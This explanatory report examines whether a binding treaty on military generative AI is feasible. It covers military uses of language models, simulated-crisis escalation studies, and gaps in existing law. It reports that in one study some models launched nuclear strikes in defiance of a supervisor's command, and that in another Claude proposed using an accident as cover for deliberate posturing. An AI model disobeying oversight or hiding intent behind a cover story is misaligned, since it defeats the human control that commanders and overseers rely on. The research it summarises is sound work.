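# A binding international treaty on military generative AI: whether it could work and what it would need to contain

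## What is military generative AI, and what makes a rule on it legally binding?

Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is artificial intelligence that produces text, images, computer code or plans in response to a request, usually with a large model trained on broad data. Military generative AI is the same technology used by armed forces or their contractors for military work, such as drafting memos or helping to choose bombing targets. International humanitarian law, the law on the conduct of armed conflict, applies to a strike regardless of the software used to plan it, but no treaty specifically covers military uses of generative AI. In late 2025, a Harvard study group found that states had no global agreement on military AI of any kind, only overlapping frameworks without legal force (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, *Code, Command, and Conflict*, 2025).

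A legally binding instrument is a treaty or protocol that international law requires the states that have joined it to follow. Whether one could work for military generative AI depends on how armed forces use the technology and how states become legally bound.

### How a general-purpose model works

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the fragment that actually follows more probable. After trillions of these adjustments, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, which lets it answer questions, summarise reports and write code.

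Image generators work differently. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025), a report for the Swiss defence procurement agency, describes the common method. Developers add random noise to real pictures in small steps and train the model to remove it. The finished model can then start from pure noise and produce a new picture, guided by a written prompt. Both kinds of model learn the statistical patterns of their training data and draw new samples from them rather than looking up an answer.

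A military unit can often adapt such a model to a task without new training. It can write standing instructions for the model, connect it to a database so that relevant documents arrive with the question, or let it operate other software. If that isn't enough, developers can train the model further on military examples. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-2026 that users of a single Pentagon platform had more than 100,000 custom AI agents (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The adapted model runs on a server inside a network that the armed forces have cleared for the material it handles. It builds its answer one fragment at a time and normally picks each fragment partly at random from the likely candidates, so two officers who type the same question can get different answers.

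Older military AI systems each did one job. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Its computer-vision software, trained on millions of labelled images, detects and classifies objects and draws a yellow box around a potential target, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Testers can show such a classifier ten thousand pictures with known answers and count its mistakes. They can't do quite the same with a generative model that writes a plan for moving a brigade, because there is no list of correct plans to check against. Boulanin (2025), in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, adds that generative models frequently "hallucinate", producing false statements as fluently as true ones, and that researchers lack robust methods for estimating how often this happens.

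The technology also has a different origin. Governments commissioned much of the older military software for specific purposes, whereas companies build large models for general use and then license them to defence ministries. Mishra and colleagues recount that Google, Meta and OpenAI at first banned military use and later dropped the ban. Smaller states that could never train such a model can now rent one. This is awkward for a treaty, because much of what it would regulate is a product that law firms and schools also use.

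### From paperwork to the weapon

What separates the uses is mainly how many human steps lie between the model's output and an act of force.

Paperwork is the military use of generative AI furthest from combat. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models. It started with Google's Gemini, and the department counted a million users within two months (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). At the end of August 2026 it added ChatGPT and Grok. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the potential user base at three million. By late September the platform had over two million users in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). These figures are the department's own, and they don't measure how much work people do with the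 platform. Pentagon officials have boasted of using it to write reports to Congress (Hale, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, 2026). The platform handles sensitive but unclassified material, and Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not intend its models for combat, according to *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Military Times, 2026). The department is developing separate tools for classified networks and warfighting.

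Another use is summarizing intelligence. Project Maven has grown into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines satellite images, drone video, intelligence reports and maps for analysts and commanders. It processes about six million pages of text a day, according to US officials cited in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, US Central Command confirmed that AI tools did the first screening of incoming data and marked "points of interest" for human analysts. Its spokesman declined to name the tools, but people familiar with the operations, cited anonymously in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026), said that Maven was one of them and that Anthropic's Claude was among the language models running on it.

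Stanley confirmed in September 2026 that Maven had helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, as Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The generative component's contribution is much less certain. Unnamed sources told the *Washington Post* that before the war, Maven with Claude generated hundreds of possible targets, supplied coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). The Pentagon did not immediately respond to the newspaper, and both companies declined to comment.

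Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans will "always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*. Palantir, which makes Maven, likewise says that people select and approve the targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). By these accounts, Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that analyses, ranks or recommends while a person formally makes the decision. Formal approval doesn't show how closely a person examined each target. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, and none of these statements gives the time a person spent on each.

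The missile strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab, on the first day of the war, shows how little outsiders can establish about AI's role in an attack. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 civilian deaths, 120 of them children; TRT World gives 175 deaths. Press accounts of a preliminary US inquiry attribute the strike to American forces working from outdated intelligence, and some also cite over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, so nobody outside the US government could test the allegation that AI played a role.

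The best-documented use of generative AI in operational planning comes from an exercise. According to Military Times, the Pentagon told Congress in May 2026 that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order in six weeks, and that a much larger staff would traditionally need six to nine months. The testimony, as reported, did not include any measure of the order's quality. For wartime planning, the only evidence is one unnamed source's claim, in an account relayed by A News, that Maven with Claude reduced weeks of preparation to something close to real time.

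Evidence on cyber operations comes largely from developers, who can see how customers use their models. Anthropic has described two cases in which the user did not need a defence contract. In November 2025 it reported that a group it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude for peacetime espionage, attacking about thirty organisations and breaking into a few, with Claude doing most of the work. It has since disclosed that an Iran-linked adversary used Claude to try to target US naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

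Advice to leaders in a crisis is harder to document. A government that asked a model for such advice would have good reason to keep it secret, and the published work is mostly simulation. Mishra and colleagues note that researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations automatically. That use is quite different from a head of government asking a model whether to retaliate.

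Generative AI is closest to the use of force when it controls a weapon, because no person has to act between its output and the force. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Boulanin writes that generative AI could help such a weapon turn a spoken order into executable code, revise a mission when circumstances change, and interpret a whole scene, where older software only recognises separate objects. He presents these as possibilities, and in April 2025 he described military adoption as still at an early stage.

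The categories are harder to separate in practice than on paper. The Marine Corps now files its routine situation reports through an application inside Maven, as Terrill mentions, and Maven also helps to pick targets. It combines older computer vision with newer language models. A rule that sorted systems by product name would treat the situation report and the target list the same way.

### How a treaty comes to bind

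International law has no parliament and few other legislators. A state takes on a treaty duty by consenting to it. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties largely codifies the steps involved, and a proposal can fail at any of them.

A treaty begins with a mandate: the UN General Assembly, the parties to an existing treaty or a group of willing governments must agree to negotiate and agree on the subject. The wording matters because some mandates let states talk for years without ever starting to negotiate a treaty. For example, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that decides by consensus, has hosted a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons since 2017. The group's most recent mandate was to work out elements of an instrument without prejudging whether that instrument would be binding.

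If negotiations succeed, the participants adopt a text. At an international conference, adoption requires a two-thirds majority by default, though a forum may set its own rule, and in the CCW a single objecting state can block adoption. Adoption settles the wording but does not bind any state. The next step is signature. In most arms treaties, signing signals an intention to join, and a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join.

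A state formally consents to be bound by a treaty when it ratifies it, after following whatever procedure its constitution requires. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve. The state's duty starts only when the treaty enters into force, and the negotiators choose the condition for that. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 needed forty ratifications and was in force by March 1999. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force because some of them have not ratified it.

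A treaty binds only the states that have joined it. The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and five European states on Russia's border have lawfully left it since 2025 by giving notice. A binding rule may also go unenforced. A state that breaches it is responsible under international law, so injured parties can demand that it stop and make reparation, and can take proportionate countermeasures. But a court often has no jurisdiction unless both sides have accepted it.

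A political commitment does not go through this process. States endorse a declaration but take on no legal duty. Mishra and colleagues list two general frameworks for this type of AI: the principles that the G20 adopted in 2019 and the G7's Hiroshima process of 2023, which relies on voluntary reporting. States can agree on such declarations quickly, and governments that would refuse a treaty may endorse them. But a later government can abandon a declaration without breaking any law.

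A framework convention is fully binding, but unlike an ordinary treaty, it sets general duties and institutions and leaves the specific rules to later protocols or annexes. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer contained hardly any concrete limits, and the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. Similarly, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) added a protocol on blinding laser weapons in 1995, fifteen years after the original text, without reopening the rest. This structure is appealing for software that changes every few months, but a state can usually join the framework and decline the protocol that would constrain it.

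A treaty on military generative AI would depend on whether states could agree to it and whether they could tell if it was being kept. Graham reported that in September 2026 the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". That remark does not address a treaty, which would set mutual limits. Secrecy could make compliance hard to check. The military command that used AI tools against Iran would not name them to a reporter, and the public knows about the language model inside Maven because people talked about it when they were not supposed to.

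## Can generative AI make a war more likely or worse?

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, intended or not. Generative AI could plausibly cause it in several ways, and language models have often escalated in simulated crises, sometimes to nuclear use. But nobody can estimate the odds of a real war from these simulations, because the same model can avoid nuclear weapons almost entirely in one experiment and use them almost every time in another. Records of how AI advice affected real decisions would be better evidence, but governments keep them secret.

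### How advice could turn into escalation

If a model can draft strike options in ten minutes, where a human staff needed a day, the commander could spend the saved time thinking. But if the enemy has a similar tool, waiting looks dangerous because the enemy may move first. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, argues that in a crisis between nuclear-armed states this pressure could push leaders to authorise a response before they understand what is happening. She bases this argument on reasoning about how such systems work rather than on experiments.

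Haste does more harm when the advice is wrong, and readers can't tell from the wording that a model has hallucinated. A model will also write a polished summary of an out-of-date database. Outdated intelligence reportedly caused the Minab school strike, whether or not AI played a part. Besides killing people, an error like that can escalate a war if the other side believes the atrocity was deliberate.

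Armed forces rely on a person to catch such errors. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, warn that people facing more information than they can absorb may come to carry out a model's proposals with minimal deliberation, which in effect leaves the decisions to the model. This can happen without anyone deciding to hand over control, because an officer who has approved two hundred sound recommendations has little reason to check the next one closely.

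Two armed forces with such tools can also provoke each other into escalating. Country A's software flags troop movements in country B as preparation for an attack, and A's staff raise the alert level. B's software then flags the alert as preparation for an attack, and B's staff disperse their missiles. Each warning is reasonable given the data behind it. People have escalated this way without computers, but more slowly, which leaves time for one government to call the other.

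Generative AI can also produce false data. A third party that wanted a war could use it to fabricate a video of a massacre or a general's order to attack. False data can also arise by accident, when one model invents a detail in a summary and a second model treats it as a reported fact. Far simpler computers produced a similar error in November 1979, when a training scenario got into the live warning system of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, and its screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack.

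A malfunction can cause the same confusion. Suppose a software fault sends a drone across a border and it hits a barracks. The side that launched it knows this was an accident, but the other side sees an attack and has reason to doubt the explanation, because a guilty government would also blame the software. Garcia adds that adversaries can hack these systems or feed them manipulated inputs, and then even the side that launched the drone may not know what happened.

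### What models do in simulated crises

Researchers test some of this by describing a country and a crisis to a language model, giving it a list of possible actions, and recording which ones it outputs.

Rivera and colleagues set up eight imaginary countries, named after colours and with goals loosely based on those of real states, and let them interact for 14 simulated days. One language model played all eight. Each day it could send messages and choose up to three actions per country from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences. They tested five models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base) in three starting scenarios (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack). *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which later reused the game, reports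 that Rivera and colleagues ran each simulation ten times.

All five models escalated, often suddenly, and most did so even from the neutral opening. The countries tended to arm against each other, and in rare cases a model chose a nuclear attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that peaceful actions still outnumbered escalatory ones. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It is a version of GPT-4 without the training on human feedback that developers use to make models follow instructions and avoid harm, and Rivera and colleagues didn't consider it representative of models in real use. Their prompt gave some countries the goal of changing the world order. It also described the model's actions as having real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

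In *Nuclear Deployed!*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models that act more independently. Fujimoto and Benz report that there were 12, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5, and the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) puts the total at 14,400 simulations. Some models took catastrophic actions without being told to, and some launched a nuclear strike in defiance of a supervisor's command. Stronger reasoning often made this more likely. Xu and colleagues built their scenarios around conflicts between the goals that developers train into models, such as being helpful and being harmless. This is a good way to find failures but gives little idea of how often they would occur in ordinary use. Even so, disobedience matters for any rule about human control, because such a rule assumes that the system stops when told to.

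The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Both sides moved at once, each picking from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. Eight of the options involved giving something up, and no model ever picked one. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

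All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear option, but a rule that Payne had added to mimic accidents escalated it to all-out war. Under this rule, the program sometimes replaced a move with a more escalatory one and told only the side whose move it had changed. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and opponents couldn't distinguish them from deliberate moves. In some games, Claude proposed in its written reasoning to use an accident as cover for deliberate nuclear posturing.

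GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A tester who had tried only the open-ended version would have called it the cautious model. The deadline made losing final, because a side that was behind at the last turn had no chance to recover. It didn't shorten the time the model had to work out each move, so the result doesn't show how compressed decision time affects the model. Each deadline also came with its own scenario, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, and he acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

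Tests that ask single questions show less escalation. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and put them to eight models. They varied which real country the model was advising, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the model could pick no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Every model picked nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never picked it. Models picked nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

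The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A staff officer who asks once would not see this variation. But stable answers aren't necessarily safe, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also picked nuclear use most often.

Models also picked a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. An earlier Jensen study, summarised by Elbaum and Panter, found models most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. The two studies measured different kinds of escalation, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a buyer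 who had read only one would get the wrong idea of how the country affects escalation.

### How much depends on the prompt

Elbaum and Panter treat this sensitivity as good news. They tested each change by running the neutral version of the 2024 game ten times with one small model, Mistral 7B. The game scores each action from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word fragment, and lowering it almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48%. Requiring the model to write down de-escalation strategies before acting cut the score by 57%. Nuclear attacks fell from about six across the ten runs to none.

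They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The experiment suggests that careful users can get calmer advice with almost no effort. But it covered one small model, and none of the changes eliminated escalation. The game also didn't measure whether the calmer countries got what they wanted. A commander who found the calmer advice useless could delete the instruction. Since adding fewer than fifty words lowered escalation this much, an equally short instruction could presumably raise it.

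In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) shifted the results just as far by changing only the language. Nine models advised one side on the last move of a board game, using a scale from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). Each model did this 30 times for each combination of language and situation. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. Five of the nine models usually recommended a launch regardless of the language.

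The prompt makes these figures less shocking. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. A launch won the game outright, the model's leadership expected a win, and the prompt did not mention civilians. Touchent wanted to see whether a model would hold back when the game gave it no reason to. The game framing also avoided refusals, since several models would not answer a direct question about a nuclear strike.

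GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, which makes the effect of the set-up easy to see.

| Experiment | What the prompt supplied | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One decision on behalf of a real nuclear-armed state, with five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | A long contest between two leaders, with territory at stake | 17% of games without a deadline, 100% of games with one |
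| Touchent | The last move of a board game, an expectation of winning, no possible retaliation | 93–100% of runs, depending on language and situation |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because a long game offers many chances to use nuclear weapons and a single question offers only one. But the studies by Touchent and by Jensen and colleagues both asked for a single decision, and their results are still at opposite ends of the scale.

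Payne's rules also rewarded escalation. The side with the more escalatory move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and enough territory won the game. One of the two leaders' profiles described him as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so it's not surprising that models playing him wrote about the value of unpredictability. Payne answers that the three models behaved very differently under identical prompts, and that each behaved consistently whichever side it played. That's a fair answer about the differences between models, but it doesn't address the overall level of nuclear use, which the rules may largely explain.

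### From a game to a war

High rates of escalation would also mean less if human experts escalated as often in the same game. Max Lamparth and colleagues tested this in 2024 by giving a US–China crisis to national security experts and to language models. Payne summarises their result as models being significantly more aggressive than people. Touchent quotes the study's milder wording, that model responses "can be more aggressive" and change significantly with the scenario. That game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether experts would have held back where Payne's models did not. Rivera and colleagues cite research from before language models, in which war games with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use. One suggested reason was that the computer models left out the non-material harms of war. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, because experts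 disagree so much that the study would have needed a very wide range of answers.

None of these experiments included a human chain of command. In a real headquarters, an officer, a lawyer, a commander and perhaps a head of government stand between a model's output and an attack, and any of them can reject the model's advice. Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. This is a serious objection to treating the games as forecasts, but its strength depends on how often people would actually reject bad advice. The experiments could not measure that, because no person received any advice.

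Invented stakes are a weaker objection to games played by models than to games played by people. A human player knows that nobody will die, and may play more recklessly than a real leader would. Payne suggests that intense fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models lack this fear. If so, they would also lack it in a real crisis. The game framing can still distort the results, because a model may answer in a game when it would refuse a real request.

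The models in the 2024 game are long out of date, and newer versions have since replaced the ones Payne used. Xu and colleagues found a link between stronger reasoning and greater risk, which gives some reason to doubt that later models are safer. The very low rate of nuclear use in the 2026 benchmark suggests that they are, but the tests differ too much to show a trend.

The models' sensitivity to how they are prompted does carry over to real use. Rivera and colleagues expect that armed forces, like researchers, will give models goals and historical context. Military operators will choose the wording, language and deadline, mostly without knowing how much each one shifts the advice.

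### Could it calm a crisis instead?

Supporters of military AI expect it to improve decisions. According to a 2024 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), they claim that models can process more information than people, work faster and help key officials communicate. They also claim that models may produce fewer emotionally driven decisions.

Generative AI could help in a crisis like the false alarm at NORAD, which officers resolved by comparing the warning with independent sensors. A model that could search radar records, maintenance logs and exercise schedules within a minute might clear up a false alarm sooner and leave a president more time to decide. Planners could also use a model to suggest ten responses that don't involve force, or to present the enemy's case before a commander acts.

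The experiments offer some evidence that models can show restraint. In one of Payne's games, Claude's reasoning described how each side's defensive preparations could look like a first strike to the other, and it then picked a less aggressive move. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played a crisis over an alliance for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini chose not to escalate in 58% of its answers.

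But the time a model saves helps only if both sides use it to think. If one side uses it to strike sooner, the other has less time than before. Elbaum and Panter, who favour using these models, warn that acting quickly and without emotion can be a weakness in a crisis, when leaders often need to see the situation from their opponents' point of view or slow things down.

None of these studies put leaders with AI advice and leaders without it through the same crisis, which researchers would have to do to settle the question. Jensen and colleagues list the effect of models on people's decisions as a subject for future work. For now, the argument that AI could calm a crisis seems much stronger when AI is used to check facts than when it is used to recommend action. An officer can check a model's claim about a radar record against the record itself, but has no similar way to check advice to threaten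 a nuclear strike.

### What a treaty could act on

States would do better to agree on how to test a complete system before it advises on the use of force than to ban "escalatory models". They would run the tests many times, with and without deadlines, and in every language the system's operators use. A ban would be a poor treaty rule because whether a model counted as escalatory would depend on the test, and developers would replace the model within months. Jensen and colleagues also warn that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the bare model inside it.

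Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A treaty could turn those statements into a legal duty. Even then, a president could be in full control of a launch while relying on a model's assessment of the threat or choosing from a list of options that a model wrote.

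Accidents misread as deliberate acts may be the easiest danger to address, because a rule about them doesn't need to mention AI models. Two governments can agree to tell each other quickly when a system malfunctions without revealing how it works, though each would still have to believe the other.

Any armed force could adopt the fixes that Elbaum and Panter tested today, but they are the hardest to put in a treaty. An operator can raise the model's temperature setting or delete an instruction in seconds, on a classified network that foreign inspectors are unlikely to see.

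## Is existing law enough?

Existing law already binds armed forces that use generative AI. It is fairly clear about a single strike, even one that a language model proposed. It provides much less guidance on how governments use such models in a crisis, how fast they adopt them, or how outsiders could check what they are doing.

An invented example helps to test each rule. Two states are at war. One side's headquarters feeds intercepted calls, drone reports and old intelligence files to a language model, which returns a ranked list of forty proposed targets. The top target is a warehouse that the model describes as a rocket store. An officer reads the entry for ten seconds and approves it. But the rockets were removed a month ago, and displaced families have moved in.

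The ten-second figure is plausible. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that some of them had spent about twenty seconds on each person flagged by Lavender, a system that marked suspected militants in Gaza. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

### Whether to fight at all

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other. The exceptions are force that the Security Council authorises and, under Article 51, self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". These rules determine whether the state in the example may fight at all, regardless of how the officer picked the warehouse.

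*Will AI fundamentally alter how wars are initiated, fought and concluded* (2024), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, discusses the possibility that an AI model could influence a decision to go to war. If a government struck first because a model wrongly predicted an invasion, trust in the model would be a weak excuse. In 2003 the International Court of Justice, ruling on US attacks on Iranian oil platforms, treated the necessity of self-defence as an objective question on which the state claiming self-defence has no discretion. But states disagree about whether they may strike before an attack has begun and, if so, how close it must be. A government could now present a model's forecast as proof that an attack was imminent.

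A government in a crisis is mostly free to do as it likes, short of using or threatening force. It may raise its alert level, disperse its missiles and move troops within its own borders on a model's advice, and no specific rule requires it to check that advice first. The humanitarian rules on attacks apply only once an armed conflict exists. Human rights law applies in peacetime, but it doesn't regulate military alerts.

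### Approving the target

The main treaty that applies during a war is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions with more than 170 parties. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but customary law, which binds states without a treaty, contains the same core rules on attacks.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. The empty warehouse is no longer a military objective, but whether the officer broke the rule depends on what he had reason to believe. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, compares two soldiers who hear rustling in a wood and open fire. The soldier who fires blindly has probably made an indiscriminate attack, while the one who has intelligence reports of an ambush from that wood probably has not. An officer who can open the intercepts behind the model's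 entry, and does, is in a similar position to the second soldier.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that some armed forces already estimate civilian casualties by computer and treat the figure as one source among several. A person still has to compare the harm with the advantage. A list sorted by military value shows the officer the advantage but not the harm to civilians, and ten seconds is hardly enough time to find that out.

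The officer most clearly breaks the rule of precaution. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and must call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The ICRC argues that people, not systems, must make these legal judgements. It warns against an officer acting as a "human rubber stamp" and against automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. It advises cross-checking a model's output against all other reasonably available intelligence.

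The officer must do whatever checking is "feasible", which states generally take to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. If the target were a launcher about to fire, the officer might have only ten seconds. A warehouse won't move, so an officer who could quickly open recent satellite pictures of it and doesn't has skipped a feasible precaution.

Cases are harder when a headquarters creates its own time pressure. Suppose its staff can properly check forty targets a day and the commander wants three hundred, close to the American pace in Iran. The commander could call the lack of time a circumstance of war. A critic could answer that the commander chose the pace and that slowing down was feasible. The protocol sets no minimum time per target and no limit on the number of targets, so a lawyer could argue either side. The ICRC only asks armed forces to consider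 "tactical patience", which means deliberately slowing some decisions to leave time for thought.

### Reviewing the software

Article 36 of the protocol could have prevented the problem before the war. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. This duty applies in peacetime, and a state that buys a system must do its own review and can't rely on the seller's assurances or another government's findings.

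It is disputed whether software that ranks targets needs such a review. A language model that produces a list is not obviously a weapon, because it doesn't injure anyone. Buchan argues that it is a "means of warfare", a term lawyers commonly use for equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. By this reasoning, Lavender needs a review even though people make the final decisions, while software that only maps terrain does not. The ICRC likewise holds that states must review decision-support systems that are part of the process of using a weapon. For other systems involved in decisions to use force or detain people, it recommends a review as good practice.

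The United States takes a narrower view. It reviews "weapons or weapon systems" as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. A 1979 US Army regulation limits a weapon system to the weapon and the necessary components that directly cause injury or damage. A model that produces a list for an officer would probably fall outside that definition. Buchan thinks that the general duty to respect humanitarian law, which binds every state, still requires some review before a system goes into use. But that duty applies at a later stage than Article 36 and covers fewer areas of law.

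Even a state that accepts the duty has to decide when a model has changed enough to count as new. Buchan's test is whether the change is material. Making a drone lighter and more fuel-efficient doesn't require a new review, but modifying defensive cyber software to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks does. The test is hard to apply to language models because, as Elbaum and Panter found, a short addition to the prompt can greatly change the output. An operator could make such an edit without thinking of it as a modification or seeking legal advice.

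A thorough review could still do a lot of good, because reviewers can attach conditions to their approval. They could allow the ranking software to be used on fixed military installations but not on individuals, and require a second source for every target. They would need help from engineers, because developers can't always explain why a model works. Without an explanation, Buchan warns, a good test record "may be more luck than judgement". But fewer than 20 states are known to conduct reviews, according to a 2019 figure he cites. Those that do usually keep the results secret, so outsiders seldom learn whether a system passed or on what conditions.

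### Who answers for the error

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, and it can't pass that responsibility to the company that supplied the model. In the warehouse example, the state would owe reparation because the officer failed to take a feasible precaution. If he had checked everything available and the intelligence was wrong, there might be no breach, because an officer can take the care the law requires and still make a mistake.

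Getting a state to admit a breach is difficult. In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. They believed it was a fighter descending towards them, although their ship's combat system had correctly recorded it as climbing. The United States agreed in 1996 to compensate the families but never accepted legal responsibility.

Criminal law reaches fewer people. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally, and an officer who trusted a targeting model's bad ranking did not intend to. Some tribunals have accepted recklessness as enough, so an officer who approved hundreds of entries without reading them might be at risk of conviction. Prosecutors have been reluctant to bring such cases. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42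 people, the US military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, because it found that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The engineers who built a targeting model would be even further removed from the decision to attack, and the International Criminal Court can't try a company.

### AI laws that leave out the armed forces

Laws written specifically for AI might have filled some of these gaps, but the two most prominent binding texts exclude military use.

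The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not cover the marketing, deployment or use of AI systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion, in Article 2(3), applies whether a ministry or a private company does the work. The same article also exempts systems outside the EU market whose output is used in the Union exclusively for those purposes. If a model running in Virginia produced a target list for a European military headquarters, the Act would therefore apply to neither the model nor the headquarters' use of the list.

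Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe must still meet the Act's duties for that product, such as technical documentation, even if it also has a defence customer. But those duties don't extend to the ministry's use of the model to rank targets. In the preamble, EU legislators explained the exclusion partly by calling public international law, which this section has just described, the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

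The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3(4) states that "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention". The wording follows the organisation's 1949 founding statute, which excludes defence from its work. Article 3(2) also lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must respect international law. This second exemption could cover an intelligence agency that prepares target files.

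### What states have promised

States have made political commitments instead. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) describes the international response to AI as a whole as "overwhelmingly non-binding", and the military part fits that description.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, held in The Hague in February 2023, produced a Call to Action (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). It calls for military AI to be used "in full accordance with international legal obligations" and lists unintended escalation among its concerns. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), 57 governments agreed to it, including the United States and China. Russia was not invited.

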